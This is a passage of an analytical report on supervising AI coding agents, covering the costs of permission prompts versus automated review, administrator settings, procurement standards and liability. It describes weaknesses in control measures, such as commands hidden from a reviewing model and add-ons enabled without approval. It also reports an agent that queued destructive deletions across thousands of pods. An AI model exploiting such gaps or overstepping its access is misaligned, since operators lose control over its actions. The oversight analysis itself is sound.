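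### What constant review costs

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer answers 200 prompts a day and spends 15 seconds on each, which is close to the median for conventional prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study. That takes 50 minutes, or about $83 at $100 an hour. One action in 10,000 is dangerous and would cost the company $20,000, so the expected loss without any review is:

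200 × 1/10,000 × $20,000 = $400 a day

A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the dangerous actions saves about $54 a day, which is $29 less than the reviewer's time costs. A reviewer who stayed as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session would still save only $68. Automated review that catches 89% saves $356 and takes almost none of the developer's time. It would wrongly block about one action a day at Anthropic's 0.4% error rate, but the agent can usually find another way to proceed.

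Several modest changes would make human review better than no review. Each row of the table changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | In the example | Human review pays for itself if |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous actions caught | 13.6% | above about 21% |
| Time per prompt | 15 seconds | below about 10 seconds |
| Cost of one accident | $20,000 | above about $31,000 |
| Frequency of dangerous actions | 1 in 10,000 | above about 1 in 6,500 |
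| Cost of the developer's time | $100 an hour | below about $65 an hour |

These thresholds are all plausible. Yan's participants took only about eight seconds per decision, and many accidents cost more than $31,000. But the example assumes a lot of danger. If nobody checked anything, each developer would have about five accidents a year, at a total cost of $100,000. If dangerous actions were ten times rarer, human review would save about $5 a day and still cost $83.

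Constant human review is much less likely to beat automated review. Even a perfect human reviewer would save $400 a day and use $83 of time, for a net gain of $317, compared with $356 for automated review. But if automated review performed as badly as it did on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, it would save only about $76 a day, and a person who caught more than 40% of the dangerous actions could do better. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45% with conventional prompts, but half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe.

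Having a person review every action on top of automated review makes little sense here. Automated review leaves $44 a day of expected loss, so having a person check all 200 actions can't save enough to cover the $83 it costs. If the person added as little protection as Anthropic's testers did, an accident would have to cost about $730,000 before the extra review was worth it. Some companies face losses that large, and an employer might also want a record of approvals to help show that it took reasonable care, but reviewing every action is an expensive way to reduce those losses or create that record.

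Reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining ones cover riskier actions or get more attention, because otherwise the costs and savings fall together. Suppose five of the 200 actions affect production systems and account for half of the $44 that automated review leaves. Spending 33 seconds on each, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best prompts, would cost about $4.60 a day. That is worthwhile if the reviewer catches at least 21% of the dangerous actions that the model missed. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of those (six of 116), but they saw ordinary prompts in the middle of a long series. With fewer, better prompts, 21% seems achievable.

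### Limits that need no attention

A read-only login works no matter how tired the developer is. If deletions of customer records made up half of the $400 expected loss, it would save $200 a day without any prompts. That is almost four times what the reviewer in the example saves by checking everything.

The restriction becomes a problem when the agent has a good reason to change the data. Someone then has to grant temporary access or do that part of the work. Sandboxes have a similar drawback. Anthropic describes them as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. A company that makes exceptions too slowly gives its developers a reason to work around the restriction.

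Hard denials also remove the decision from the user, but they work only if the reviewing model recognizes the forbidden action. For example, auto mode's designers intended it never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But a malicious software package can hide what a command does from the reviewing model. The programmer Simon Willison raised this problem on his blog the day after Anthropic's announcement. He accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

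For an employer, that suggests restricting access first, using automated review for most of what remains, and saving forced approvals for the few actions that are both necessary and hard to undo. Anthropic argues that auto mode outperforms people, but it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

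## What administrators choose when they have the power

Administrators already have most of the settings they need to restrict an agent's access and force approval for a few dangerous actions. The claim that they act as a counterweight also assumes that they, or the managers above them, want more caution than users do. Some companies refuse the loosest settings, but others have used the same authority to remove permission prompts for their whole staff. Nobody has published representative figures on how often administrators do either.

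### Why an employer might want more caution

A developer who leaves an agent running overnight gets the finished work in the morning, and normally doesn't have to cover the loss if the agent deletes a database. The company's security and legal staff get little credit for the work, but they have to explain the deletion to customers and perhaps to a regulator. If those staff can veto an agent's settings, the company is likely to be more cautious than its developers.

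That is roughly what happened at Nuro, which refused to let its engineers skip permissions. But Nuro now has less human review than Kai Zhou's shelved prototype would have provided. By Vorwerck's account, the prototype automatically approved only the routine 90% of actions, whereas auto mode also lets a model decide on most of the sensitive ones. Nuro's engineers also forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it.

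Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, adopted auto mode because constant permission prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely, according to Anthropic. Auto mode is stricter than bypass mode. Gusto also routes its agents' connections to outside tools through a proxy it controls, which inspects prompts and limits what the tools can do.

Gusto found that about 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 included an auto mode denial, and Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the reviewing model is useful. That may be right, but wrongful denials could account for much of the 10%. At the 0.4% error rate that Anthropic measured on its own staff's actions, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful denial. To know whether auto mode is protecting the company, an administrator has to look at what it blocked.

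Both companies are plausible examples of institutional caution, but Anthropic chose them to advertise auto mode. It would have been unlikely to choose a company that had banned auto mode or one that let everybody use bypass mode.

One survey seems to show similar caution on a much larger scale. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that about 60% of business leaders say they have "intentionally slowed implementation" of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. They cite *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*, a World Economic Forum article by Apotheker (2026), a partner at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Apotheker gives the figure for chief executives, not business leaders in general. It comes from BCG's annual AI survey, which included 640 chief executives, mostly at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

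BCG's published slides from the survey, *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), contain neither the 60% figure nor the question that produced it. "Implementation" could mean anything from a customer-service chatbot to a coding agent. A chief executive who delayed agents by three months and then let them run in bypass mode could truthfully have said yes. The figure is decent evidence that executives worry about errors, but almost no evidence of which permission settings they prefer.

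The slides suggest that concerns about AI are also changing. When BCG asked respondents for their top three, 41% chose a lack of control over AI's decisions or understanding of them, down seven points from 2025. The share choosing technological failure rose six points to 38% over the same period.

### What an employer gains from fewer prompts

Administrators can use the same authority to loosen supervision, as Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, did. In February 2026, it gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to the company's sales, support and data systems. Garner encourages employees to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive parts of their jobs. At first, someone had to maintain lists of approved commands by hand, and Claude Code still rejected chained commands. Garner then used managed settings to make auto mode the default for everyone.

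Many of those 550 people presumably don't write software for a living and might never have changed the setting themselves. Their employer reduced human approval on their behalf.

Garner did keep other kinds of control. It standardized the workflows its engineers' agents follow, and it collects telemetry, automatic records of how people use the tool. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner, told Vorwerck that letting everyone build their own workflows without telemetry would be very dangerous. Telemetry helps a company find and correct bad habits, but it is less useful against a single deletion at 3 a.m. unless someone is watching or an alarm can stop the agent.

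Anthropic made the same choice for all of its own Claude Code use, although it has a lot to lose. In one long session, an agent there tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A cautious employer could conclude that auto mode works, or that the agent should never have had so much access.

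The benefits to an employer could be large. Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. It also found a 25% difference in pull requests among business users. Suppose auto mode causes only a fifth of that difference, and the resulting 5% increase in pull requests means 5% more useful work. If a developer's time costs $800 a day, the employer would gain $40 a day for each developer.

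The employer should then want any looser setting that adds less than $40 per developer per day to the losses it pays for. It would break even at one extra $20,000 accident per developer every 500 working days, or about every two years. For a company with 100 developers, that equals one extra $2 million accident over the same period.

Removing routine approval prompts brings most of the gain, while a few actions probably account for most of the potential loss. An employer that accepts this reasoning will want fewer prompts overall but more protection for its production systems. It will agree with its developers about most of their work and may overrule them about the rest. It will also leave out harm to customers and other outsiders, unless they can make it pay for that harm.

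Some of the remaining caution at these companies comes from users. Zhou switches to interactive mode when Claude Code reviews a colleague's code for him, and he checks each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, verifies every tool call by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure. Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't like Claude acting on his behalf in conversations.

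This doesn't fit well with the idea that users are reckless and employers are careful. But a vendor chose the interviewees, and the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed varied widely in how much autonomy they gave their agents. An administrator's rule would also cover colleagues who are less careful than Kunsman.

### Pressure from above the administrator

An administrator who wants more caution may not be able to get it. In BCG's January survey, 72% of chief executives said they were the main decision-maker on AI in their organization, and half believed their job depended on getting AI right. Only 6% of companies planned to cut AI investment if it failed to pay off within a year.

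Chief executives feel pressure too. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) reports a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members. About 60% of the chief executives said their board was rushing AI transformation. On average, chief executives thought 35% of their performance evaluation depended on hitting targets for returns on AI, while board members put the share at 27%. Board members who were less confident in their knowledge of AI were more likely to say their company was moving too slowly.

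BCG found that about 60% of chief executives had slowed AI down, and a few months later that about 60% thought their boards were rushing it. The samples differed, but the findings are compatible, since a chief executive can worry about errors and still face pressure to move faster. BCG sells advice on AI transformation, and neither set of published results covers permission settings. Still, the results suggest that an administrator who proposes more permission prompts will have to persuade executives who expect their boards to judge them partly on the financial returns from AI.

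### How the 2026 default reached enterprise customers

Anthropic's 2026 change to Claude Code's default came close to testing what administrators prefer. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, it still described the existing approval prompts as "a safe default". Auto mode was optional, and in the desktop app it was off until somebody enabled it in the organization's settings. By August, Anthropic considered auto mode the better default, and on the 7th it announced that new sessions on individual and Team plans would start in auto mode a week later. The change took effect on August 14, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) for the Apple news site 9to5Mac.

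Team plans can include fairly large companies, since they allow up to 150 users, according to *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* (emi, 2026), a guide on the blog of the Japanese technology company Classmethod. A firm of that size had one week to react. If its administrator had already set a default in managed settings, nothing changed. Otherwise, developers who had never chosen a mode started in auto mode from then on.

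Anthropic kept auto mode optional for longer for Enterprise customers, and for companies that use Claude through its developer platform or cloud providers such as Amazon, to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to end this exception in about a month, after notifying Enterprise administrators. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, again for individual and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organizations.

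The exception has since ended for Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions there start in auto mode on every plan and through every provider unless someone has chosen another mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's changelog for November 4 refers to a later version, so 2.1.283 was out by then. Enterprise customers on older versions keep Manual mode as their default until they update.

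Anthropic made one lasting exception, for organizations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US law that protects health records. Their sessions still start in Manual mode, but developers can switch to auto mode or bypass mode if the administrator hasn't disabled them. A message at the start of each terminal session explains how.

Anthropic has also made Manual mode easy to leave. Where auto mode is available, a prompt for an ordinary shell command includes an option to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode. Claude Code omits this option from forced approvals. If an administrator sets Manual as the default and does nothing else, impatient developers can therefore switch to auto mode at any of these ordinary prompts.

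Administrators' decisions during those weeks would be good evidence of what they want. Those who distrusted automated review could have disabled it, and those who liked it could have made it the default early, as Garner did. Anthropic has not published how many organizations did either. Its August figures on modes and permission rules count users and sessions, without separating employees from people who have no administrator. The exception is modest evidence that large customers expect time to review such a change, but it delayed the new default by less than three months.

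Some administrators may not have made a decision. In *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, Ganglani (2026) warned software teams on November 23 that their supervision might have loosened without anyone approving it, and said "almost nobody caught" the new default. Ganglani doesn't say how many teams were affected, and Anthropic had promised Enterprise administrators an email, but probably not all of them would have read it and acted on it.

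If an administrator has not set a policy, developers who never chose a mode now start in auto mode instead of Manual mode. Developers who had made bypass mode their personal default stay in it, because Claude Code keeps that setting. On individual and Team plans, it shows these users a one-time offer to switch to auto mode, but Enterprise staff usually don't see it. The new default therefore removes prompts for people who were still seeing them, but doesn't change the least supervised sessions. The company may still be safer overall, given how poorly people review routine prompts, but it would benefit more if its administrator also disabled bypass mode.

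Even an attentive administrator has to keep checking for changes to the controls. Between October 30 and November 9, Anthropic's changelog listed a new setting that, in every permission mode, stops the agent's file-editing tools from writing outside its working folders. Anthropic also stopped asking developers on Team and Enterprise accounts to approve managed settings that arrive from its server, so developers can no longer refuse those settings at that point.

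But Anthropic also let mods, add-ons that Claude can write for itself, turn on without approval in auto and bypass modes. This applies even at organizations that forbid commands outside the sandbox or restrict network access to approved sites. An administrator who chose settings carefully in September would have had to read several long lists of changes to learn that this protection had weakened.

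### How many companies have rules for agents

There is no representative data on how many organizations disable bypass mode or require approvals, so the nearest substitute is research on governance in general. According to Trout and colleagues, Deloitte found in January 2026 that only one in five businesses reported having a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

Adoption was moving much faster. Trout and colleagues estimate that companies' spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025. In BCG's January survey, companies expected to double their AI spending in 2026, from about 0.8% of revenue to 1.7%, and chief executives had committed more than 30% of their AI investment to agents.

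The one-in-five figure is limited because businesses were describing their own maturity and answered before auto mode existed. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in showing that companies manage them badly.

Mature governance isn't necessarily strict. Garner has telemetry and standard workflows, so it could reasonably describe its governance as mature, and it decided that auto mode should be the default for everyone. A company with no governance model might have most of its developers in Manual mode because it hasn't updated Claude Code. Deloitte's figure is therefore more useful as a rough guide to how many companies have thought carefully about their agents' autonomy. At the others, the vendor's default and developers' habits probably matter more than what administrators want.

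In the Classmethod guide, emi mentions getting many questions about which rules and settings organizations need. One of the guide's sample policies is much like the earlier one for Claude Code, but it forces approval for `terraform apply`, a command that changes cloud infrastructure, instead of for `psql`. It leaves auto mode available, so developers could still work without most prompts.

This is a sensible policy for an employer that wants both speed and protection. But it is an example of what administrators could do, and those who ask for such guidance are probably more careful than average.

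### Agents the company hasn't approved

Strict rules can also drive employees to agents that the company hasn't approved. There are no reliable figures on how often this happens, and companies are badly placed to collect them. Anthropic's Compliance API lets Enterprise customers retrieve records of staff activity. Even for approved accounts, as emi points out, it doesn't record every command or local file access in Claude Code. An employee's personal account wouldn't appear in the company's records, so the company would have to find the agent through its own device or network logs.

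A small amount of unsanctioned use could cancel the benefit of a stricter policy. In the earlier example, the expected loss per developer per day was $44 with automated review and $400 with no review. Suppose new rules cut the $44 by a fifth, to about $35, but annoy some developers enough that they switch to unreviewed agents on personal accounts, with the same access to company data. If about one developer in 40 does this, the company is no better off than before.

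Gusto's experience makes this more plausible, although its engineers were drifting toward bypass mode in a tool the company had approved. An employer that cares a great deal about safety might therefore allow auto mode because it expects a ban to make things worse. Its settings could then match those of an employer that cares only about speed, so we could not fully learn how much caution administrators want even from a complete census of their settings.

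## Procurement requirements and audits

A company can demand caution before it buys an agent by refusing to purchase until the vendor answers its questions, produces a certificate or agrees to a test. At that stage the vendor still wants the sale, and the company's staff have not grown used to working without approval prompts. But most purchasing conditions produce documents about an agent without changing what it can do. The leading AI standards mostly let the company decide whether to require human approval, and the laws that require human oversight cover only some uses.

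### What a buyer can demand

Suppose the company whose agent deleted its customer records had negotiated with the vendor first. It might have begun with a security questionnaire about what data the product can reach and which permissions it needs. The answers could have revealed that the agent had a bypass mode. But a questionnaire restrains an agent only if somebody reads the answers and rejects the product or changes a setting. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advise buyers to request a vendor's impact assessments before activating new features, and to use them in writing rules for staff. The assessments could have protected the records only through such rules.

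The company might also have required a certificate. This excludes vendors that don't have one, but the certificate describes the product the auditor examined, and the customer may later set it up differently. A certified agent can still have a login that lets it delete the customer database. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which issues certificates for AI agents, acknowledged this limit in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation*. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, that vendors' certifications "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

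Audit logs would have shown which command deleted the records and whether anyone approved it. AIUC recommends logging each tool call's details and results, the permissions the agent used, and any human approvals or overrides. It warns against relying on the agent's account of its reasoning, which may not match how the agent reached its decision. Logs can't prevent a deletion, but they help repair the damage. An employer can also use them to find staff who approve everything within two seconds. A buyer should check the logs for gaps like those in Anthropic's Compliance API.

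Notice of changes is useful because an agent may behave differently after a company has tested it. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a different model version, new tools or credentials, longer memory and altered approval thresholds. Notice limits autonomy only if the buyer can delay the change or turn it off. Otherwise, the buyer only has a record that the change happened. Enterprise customers, for example, could decline Anthropic's new default by setting Manual mode.

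The right to test an agent can restrain it much more, provided the company won't deploy it until it passes. AIUC gives the hypothetical example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund or use the wrong payment tool. A tester tries to make it take forbidden actions, reach restricted data and exceed its task. The company records the failures, has them fixed, tests again and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A tester at the company in the earlier example could have put old-looking live records in one table and real test data in another, then watched which table the agent deleted. If it deleted the live records, the company could have removed its permission to delete anything.

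Finally, the company could have insisted on a right to switch the agent off. A company can usually revoke an agent's login without asking the vendor, so this right matters most when the agent runs on the vendor's systems with credentials that the vendor holds. An off switch limits how long a bad run lasts. It would not have saved the first table because everyone was asleep, but an alarm connected to it might have saved the second.

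### Human approval in the four main standards

Many buyers would rather require a recognized standard than write their own conditions. Trout and colleagues compare four such standards. ISO 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a US government standards agency, is voluntary guidance. STAR for AI focuses on cybersecurity, and AIUC-1 is specifically for agents. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, and they disclose this in the paper. The table combines the paper's comparison with any provisions on human approval in each standard.

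| | Issuer | Revisions | Performance tests | Human approval of agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization, with a partner body | Every several years | Required, with no pass mark | Human review is a suggestion |
| NIST framework | US government | Every several years | Recommended, with no pass mark | Each organization defines its own oversight |
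| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | No known schedule | Required, with no pass mark | Guidance calls for approval of high-impact decisions |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, a private company | Quarterly | Quarterly, with pass marks | Optional |

The Indian edition of ISO 42001, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text unchanged. Organizations need not use all the controls it lists. One control requires event logs, at least while the system is in use. Another requires organizations to set objectives for responsible use. Its guidance suggests "involving human reviewers to check the outputs of the AI system", with authority to override the system's decisions, but organizations don't have to justify leaving out such guidance.

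A company could therefore probably earn ISO 42001 certification while its agents ran in bypass mode, as long as it had assessed the risk and documented its decision. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* describes the standard as light on detail. The lack of detail lets ISO 42001 apply to almost any organization, but it also makes the certificate a poor guide to how closely people supervise a particular agent. The text is also changing slowly, since the European edition listed in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* dates from 2026 but keeps the 2023 wording.

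NIST's framework similarly leaves open how much oversight is required. It recommends, among other outcomes, that "processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented" and that someone has the means and the responsibility to deactivate a system that isn't working as intended. An organization could meet the first recommendation by documenting that its agents need no approvals. NIST doesn't certify anyone, so a buyer can only ask how a vendor follows the framework.

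STAR for AI comes closest to requiring human approval. Its control on human supervision calls for measures that ensure "human oversight and control of the AI system", and the Cloud Security Alliance recommends checkpoints where a person must approve high-impact decisions before they take effect. It also advises customers to set thresholds, such as a level of risk, above which a person must review the AI's recommendation before anyone acts on it. However, each company chooses its own thresholds, and the advice assumes that the AI recommends and a person acts, while an agent may do both. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges in its introduction to AIUC-1 that ordinary human oversight doesn't apply in the same way once an agent completes a whole workflow by itself.

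For the control set behind STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) also call for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. An annual assessment would catch a missing approval policy but could easily miss a setting that changed between assessments.

AIUC-1 is the most specific of the four about what agents can do. Its controls come in two grades, "shoulds" and "mays". To restrict unsafe tool calls, a vendor should limit the agent to approved functions, cap the rate and value of its transactions, and log what it does. "Requiring human approval for sensitive tool operations" is only a "may", so the certificate does not prove that a person approves dangerous actions. According to AIUC, the requirements to flag high-risk outputs for human review and to let users pause or stop the agent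 are also optional.

AIUC's priorities are still defensible, given how often people approve dangerous commands. A cap on transactions applies whether or not anyone is paying attention. Outside specialists must also test the agent for unauthorized tool calls every three months. Of the four standards, AIUC-1 probably restricts agents the most, mainly without relying on human approval.

Frequent revision also helps. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* (2026) lists 49 requirements in the January version. By July, AIUC had raised the total to 51 by adding one on leaked passwords and other credentials and one on security flaws in code that agents write. Both matter a great deal for coding agents. A comparable change to ISO 42001 might take years.

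### Auditing the approvals themselves

Buyers who want human approval can find stricter wording in the Secure Controls Framework's *Human-in-the-Loop & Escalation* (2026), a control that companies can copy into their own policies. It calls for mechanisms "to require human review and clear escalation paths for approval" when an AI action is high-risk or ambiguous.

LatticeFlow AI's audit test *Human Approval for High-Risk Actions* checks whether an application has an approval step for each action its operator has listed as high-risk. The reviewing model can point out other dangerous actions, but these don't affect the score. A company that lists one action and adds an approval step for it gets a full score, even if its agent can delete a database without approval.

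An audit of this kind also reveals little about whether people read what they approve. *Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, goes somewhat further. It suggests checklists and standard procedures for reviewers, which an auditor can inspect. The auditor would learn more from how reviewers handle fake dangerous requests, like those an employer could plant.

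Auditors could also try to measure autonomy directly. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose scoring an agent on how rigid its preferences are, how far it proceeds without human guidance, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They would estimate these qualities from patterns inside the model and then adjust them. Regulators could set lower limits for riskier work.

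Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this works. A buyer would need the vendor's help, because most customers can't see inside a commercial model. The approach would also miss part of the problem, because the damage a model can do depends on its permissions as well as its persistence. Even a model that often stops to ask questions can do a lot of damage if its permissions are broad.

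### AIUC's overlapping roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, collects evidence and writes reports, and BSI audits companies' policies and operational controls. *What is AIUC-1*, published by ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that has both the certificate and the insurance, calls AIUC-1 the first independent standard of its kind. The standard is independent of the companies seeking certification, but AIUC sets the pass mark and earns more money when more companies pass.

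In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too generous. AIUC's founders reply that its insurance business gives it a reason to be strict, since accidents involving certified agents would cost it money. That is a reasonable answer if AIUC bears a substantial share of the losses, but the incentive is weaker if other insurers bear most of them.

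Zeltser also points out that the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. He advises buyers to find out what the auditor examined and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few certifiers could give many institutions false confidence at once.

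### Public rules for buyers and deployers

Law can make oversight a condition of use even when the buyer doesn't want it. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, vendors must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

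Neither article generally requires a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except in some policing and border control cases. This is stricter than a forced approval in Claude Code, which one developer can give alone.

The Act's definition of high-risk also leaves out much of what agents do. It includes systems that rank job applicants or assess people's credit, but a coding agent with access to customer records normally wouldn't qualify. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until then, European buyers who want these protections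 mostly have to ask for them.

The US federal government sets conditions for its own purchases. The White House budget office issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. If an agency relies on AI for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, it must test the system before using it, monitor it, and provide human oversight and a way to intervene. It must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The purchasing memorandum also directs agencies to seek contract terms that provide for continued monitoring and require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features.

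These rules can restrain an agent because an agency may have to switch off a system that doesn't comply. But they let agencies decide what adequate oversight is, and they don't treat routine coding as high-impact. Another memorandum, in December 2025, added contract requirements on the truthfulness and political neutrality of language models, but these don't affect how often an agent asks permission.

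FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerages, gives financial firms more specific advice about agents in its 2026 oversight report. The risks it identifies include agents acting without human validation and approval, or exceeding the authority their users meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider where to keep a person involved and how to track and restrict what agents do.

FINRA's report creates no new legal duties, but brokerages already have to supervise their business, and a firm would find it awkward to explain why it ignored a danger its regulator had described. The report may therefore influence a compliance department more than a voluntary standard would. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance, which is also voluntary, covers similar topics. According to AIUC, it includes limits on agents' access, boundaries for human approval and kill switches.

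Illinois's SB 315 requires independent auditors to examine large AI developers every year from 2028. The audits don't cover a bank that uses one of those developers' agents, so a developer could receive an excellent report while the bank ran the developer's agent in bypass mode with full access to customer accounts.

### Whether certification predicts fewer incidents

AIUC-1 dates only from 2025, so it is too early to know whether certified agents cause fewer accidents. Results from older kinds of certification vary widely.

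A poorly run certification scheme can leave buyers worse off than no scheme at all. In a 2011 study of online trust seals, Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify applicants, and untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal than trustworthy ones did.

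The UK government reports that organizations with Cyber Essentials, an information security certificate for basic protections such as firewalls, software updates and access control, make 92% fewer insurance claims than those without it. The government has an interest in promoting its own scheme, and much of the difference may have existed before certification, because careful organizations are more likely to apply. The certificate can still help a buyer identify careful suppliers, but requiring a careless supplier to get it may not reduce that supplier's claims by anything like 92%.

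Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel tried to separate these two effects for OHSAS 18001, a workplace-safety standard. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but that certification itself also reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. This is encouraging for ISO 42001, which is also a management-system standard, though companies have had much longer to learn how to prevent workplace injuries than agents' mistakes.

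Electrical safety is another encouraging precedent. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to test electrical products. According to Trout and colleagues, UL introduced a standard in 1996 for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code required such devices from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failures fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Many other things changed in those 23 years, so the decline can't all be due to the standard. Building codes also gave the standard legal force, whereas AIUC-1 depends on customers asking for it.

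If certification reduced agents' accidents by the same 20%, it would be worth having but would not replace technical limits. In the earlier example, automated review left an expected loss of $44 per developer per day, and a 20% reduction would save about $9. If deletions of customer records accounted for half of the $44, a read-only login would save $22 by preventing them, and the company could set one up without waiting for an audit.

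### Small buyers

Large customers can negotiate terms, but a small firm usually has to accept the vendor's standard ones or choose another product, and it may have few alternatives. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments.

When Anthropic changed a default in August, Enterprise customers got extra notice automatically as part of their plan. A ten-person company on a Team plan had little chance of getting the same notice by asking.

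Small firms are also less able to use the rights they do have. Suppose a proper test of an agent costs $20,000, which is $20 per developer at a company with 1,000 developers and $2,000 at a company with ten. The small company will sensibly skip the test and look for a certificate. Small companies therefore benefit most from certification, but they are also the least able to check what it covers.

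If enough large buyers insist on AIUC-1, a vendor may get its product certified for everyone, which would benefit smaller customers too. Zeltser considers demand from buyers the clearest reason for a vendor to seek certification. Shared audits, which AIUC recommends for financial institutions, could also spread the cost. But some protections, such as GitHub's control over bypass permissions, are available only to customers with enterprise licenses.

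A small firm may face more pressure from its customers than it can put on its vendors. A bank, for example, can require a ten-person software contractor to keep agents away from live data, have a second person approve changes, and produce logs on request. If the contractor wants the work, it can't easily refuse, even if it has no administrator and its developers would prefer bypass mode. But these conditions will do little unless the bank checks the logs or controls the contractor's access to its systems.

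## Legal liability for what an agent does

A bank can make its contractor careful only if it thinks to set conditions in advance. Liability doesn't depend on such conditions, because people harmed by an agent can sue its deployer or vendor even if they have never dealt with either. The fear of a lawsuit could therefore restrain deployers that no customer or auditor checks.

Courts and legislatures have mostly refused to let companies avoid liability by blaming their software, which helps make liability a check on agents. But judges have decided few cases about agents, and the law often gives no compensation for financial losses and deleted business data, the harms that workplace agents are especially likely to cause. Large companies whose agents can injure, mislead or discriminate against outsiders have the clearest reason to be careful.

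### Negligence, vicarious liability and product liability

Suppose the deleted customer records included the order history of a small online shop, which lost $50,000 in sales as a result. The agent has no money and isn't a legal person, so the shop has to sue a person or a company.

The shop's claim would probably start with negligence, which is carelessness that the law requires someone to pay for. According to *AI liability*, a guide to English law by the law firm A&O Shearman, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused a loss that was sufficiently foreseeable. The shop could argue that no careful company leaves an agent alone overnight with a login that can delete live records.

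The employer might reply that the shop lost only money. English and US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, partly because businesses can deal with such losses in their contracts. They make exceptions, including for some misleading statements, but a shop that lost sales would often do better to rely on its contract with the employer.

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. An agent is not an employee, but the developer who runs it is, and A&O Shearman gives an employee's misuse of AI as the obvious example. If the developer carelessly used bypass mode, the employer would normally be liable for any resulting harm, even if a written policy had forbidden that mode. Employers therefore have a good reason to enforce their rules through managed settings instead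 of relying on a written policy.

The law treats a careless employee and a faulty agent differently. An employer is responsible when its clerk carelessly deletes a shop's records, even if the clerk's managers did nothing wrong. If an agent makes the same mistake, the shop has to show that some person was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising it. A company could therefore reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with an agent.

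Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. It mainly concerns vendors. In the UK, it generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, such as a car, that causes death, injury or damage to private property. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the law treats standalone software. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Even if software does count, product liability law probably would not compensate the shop for lost sales.

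### When an employer owes someone a forced approval

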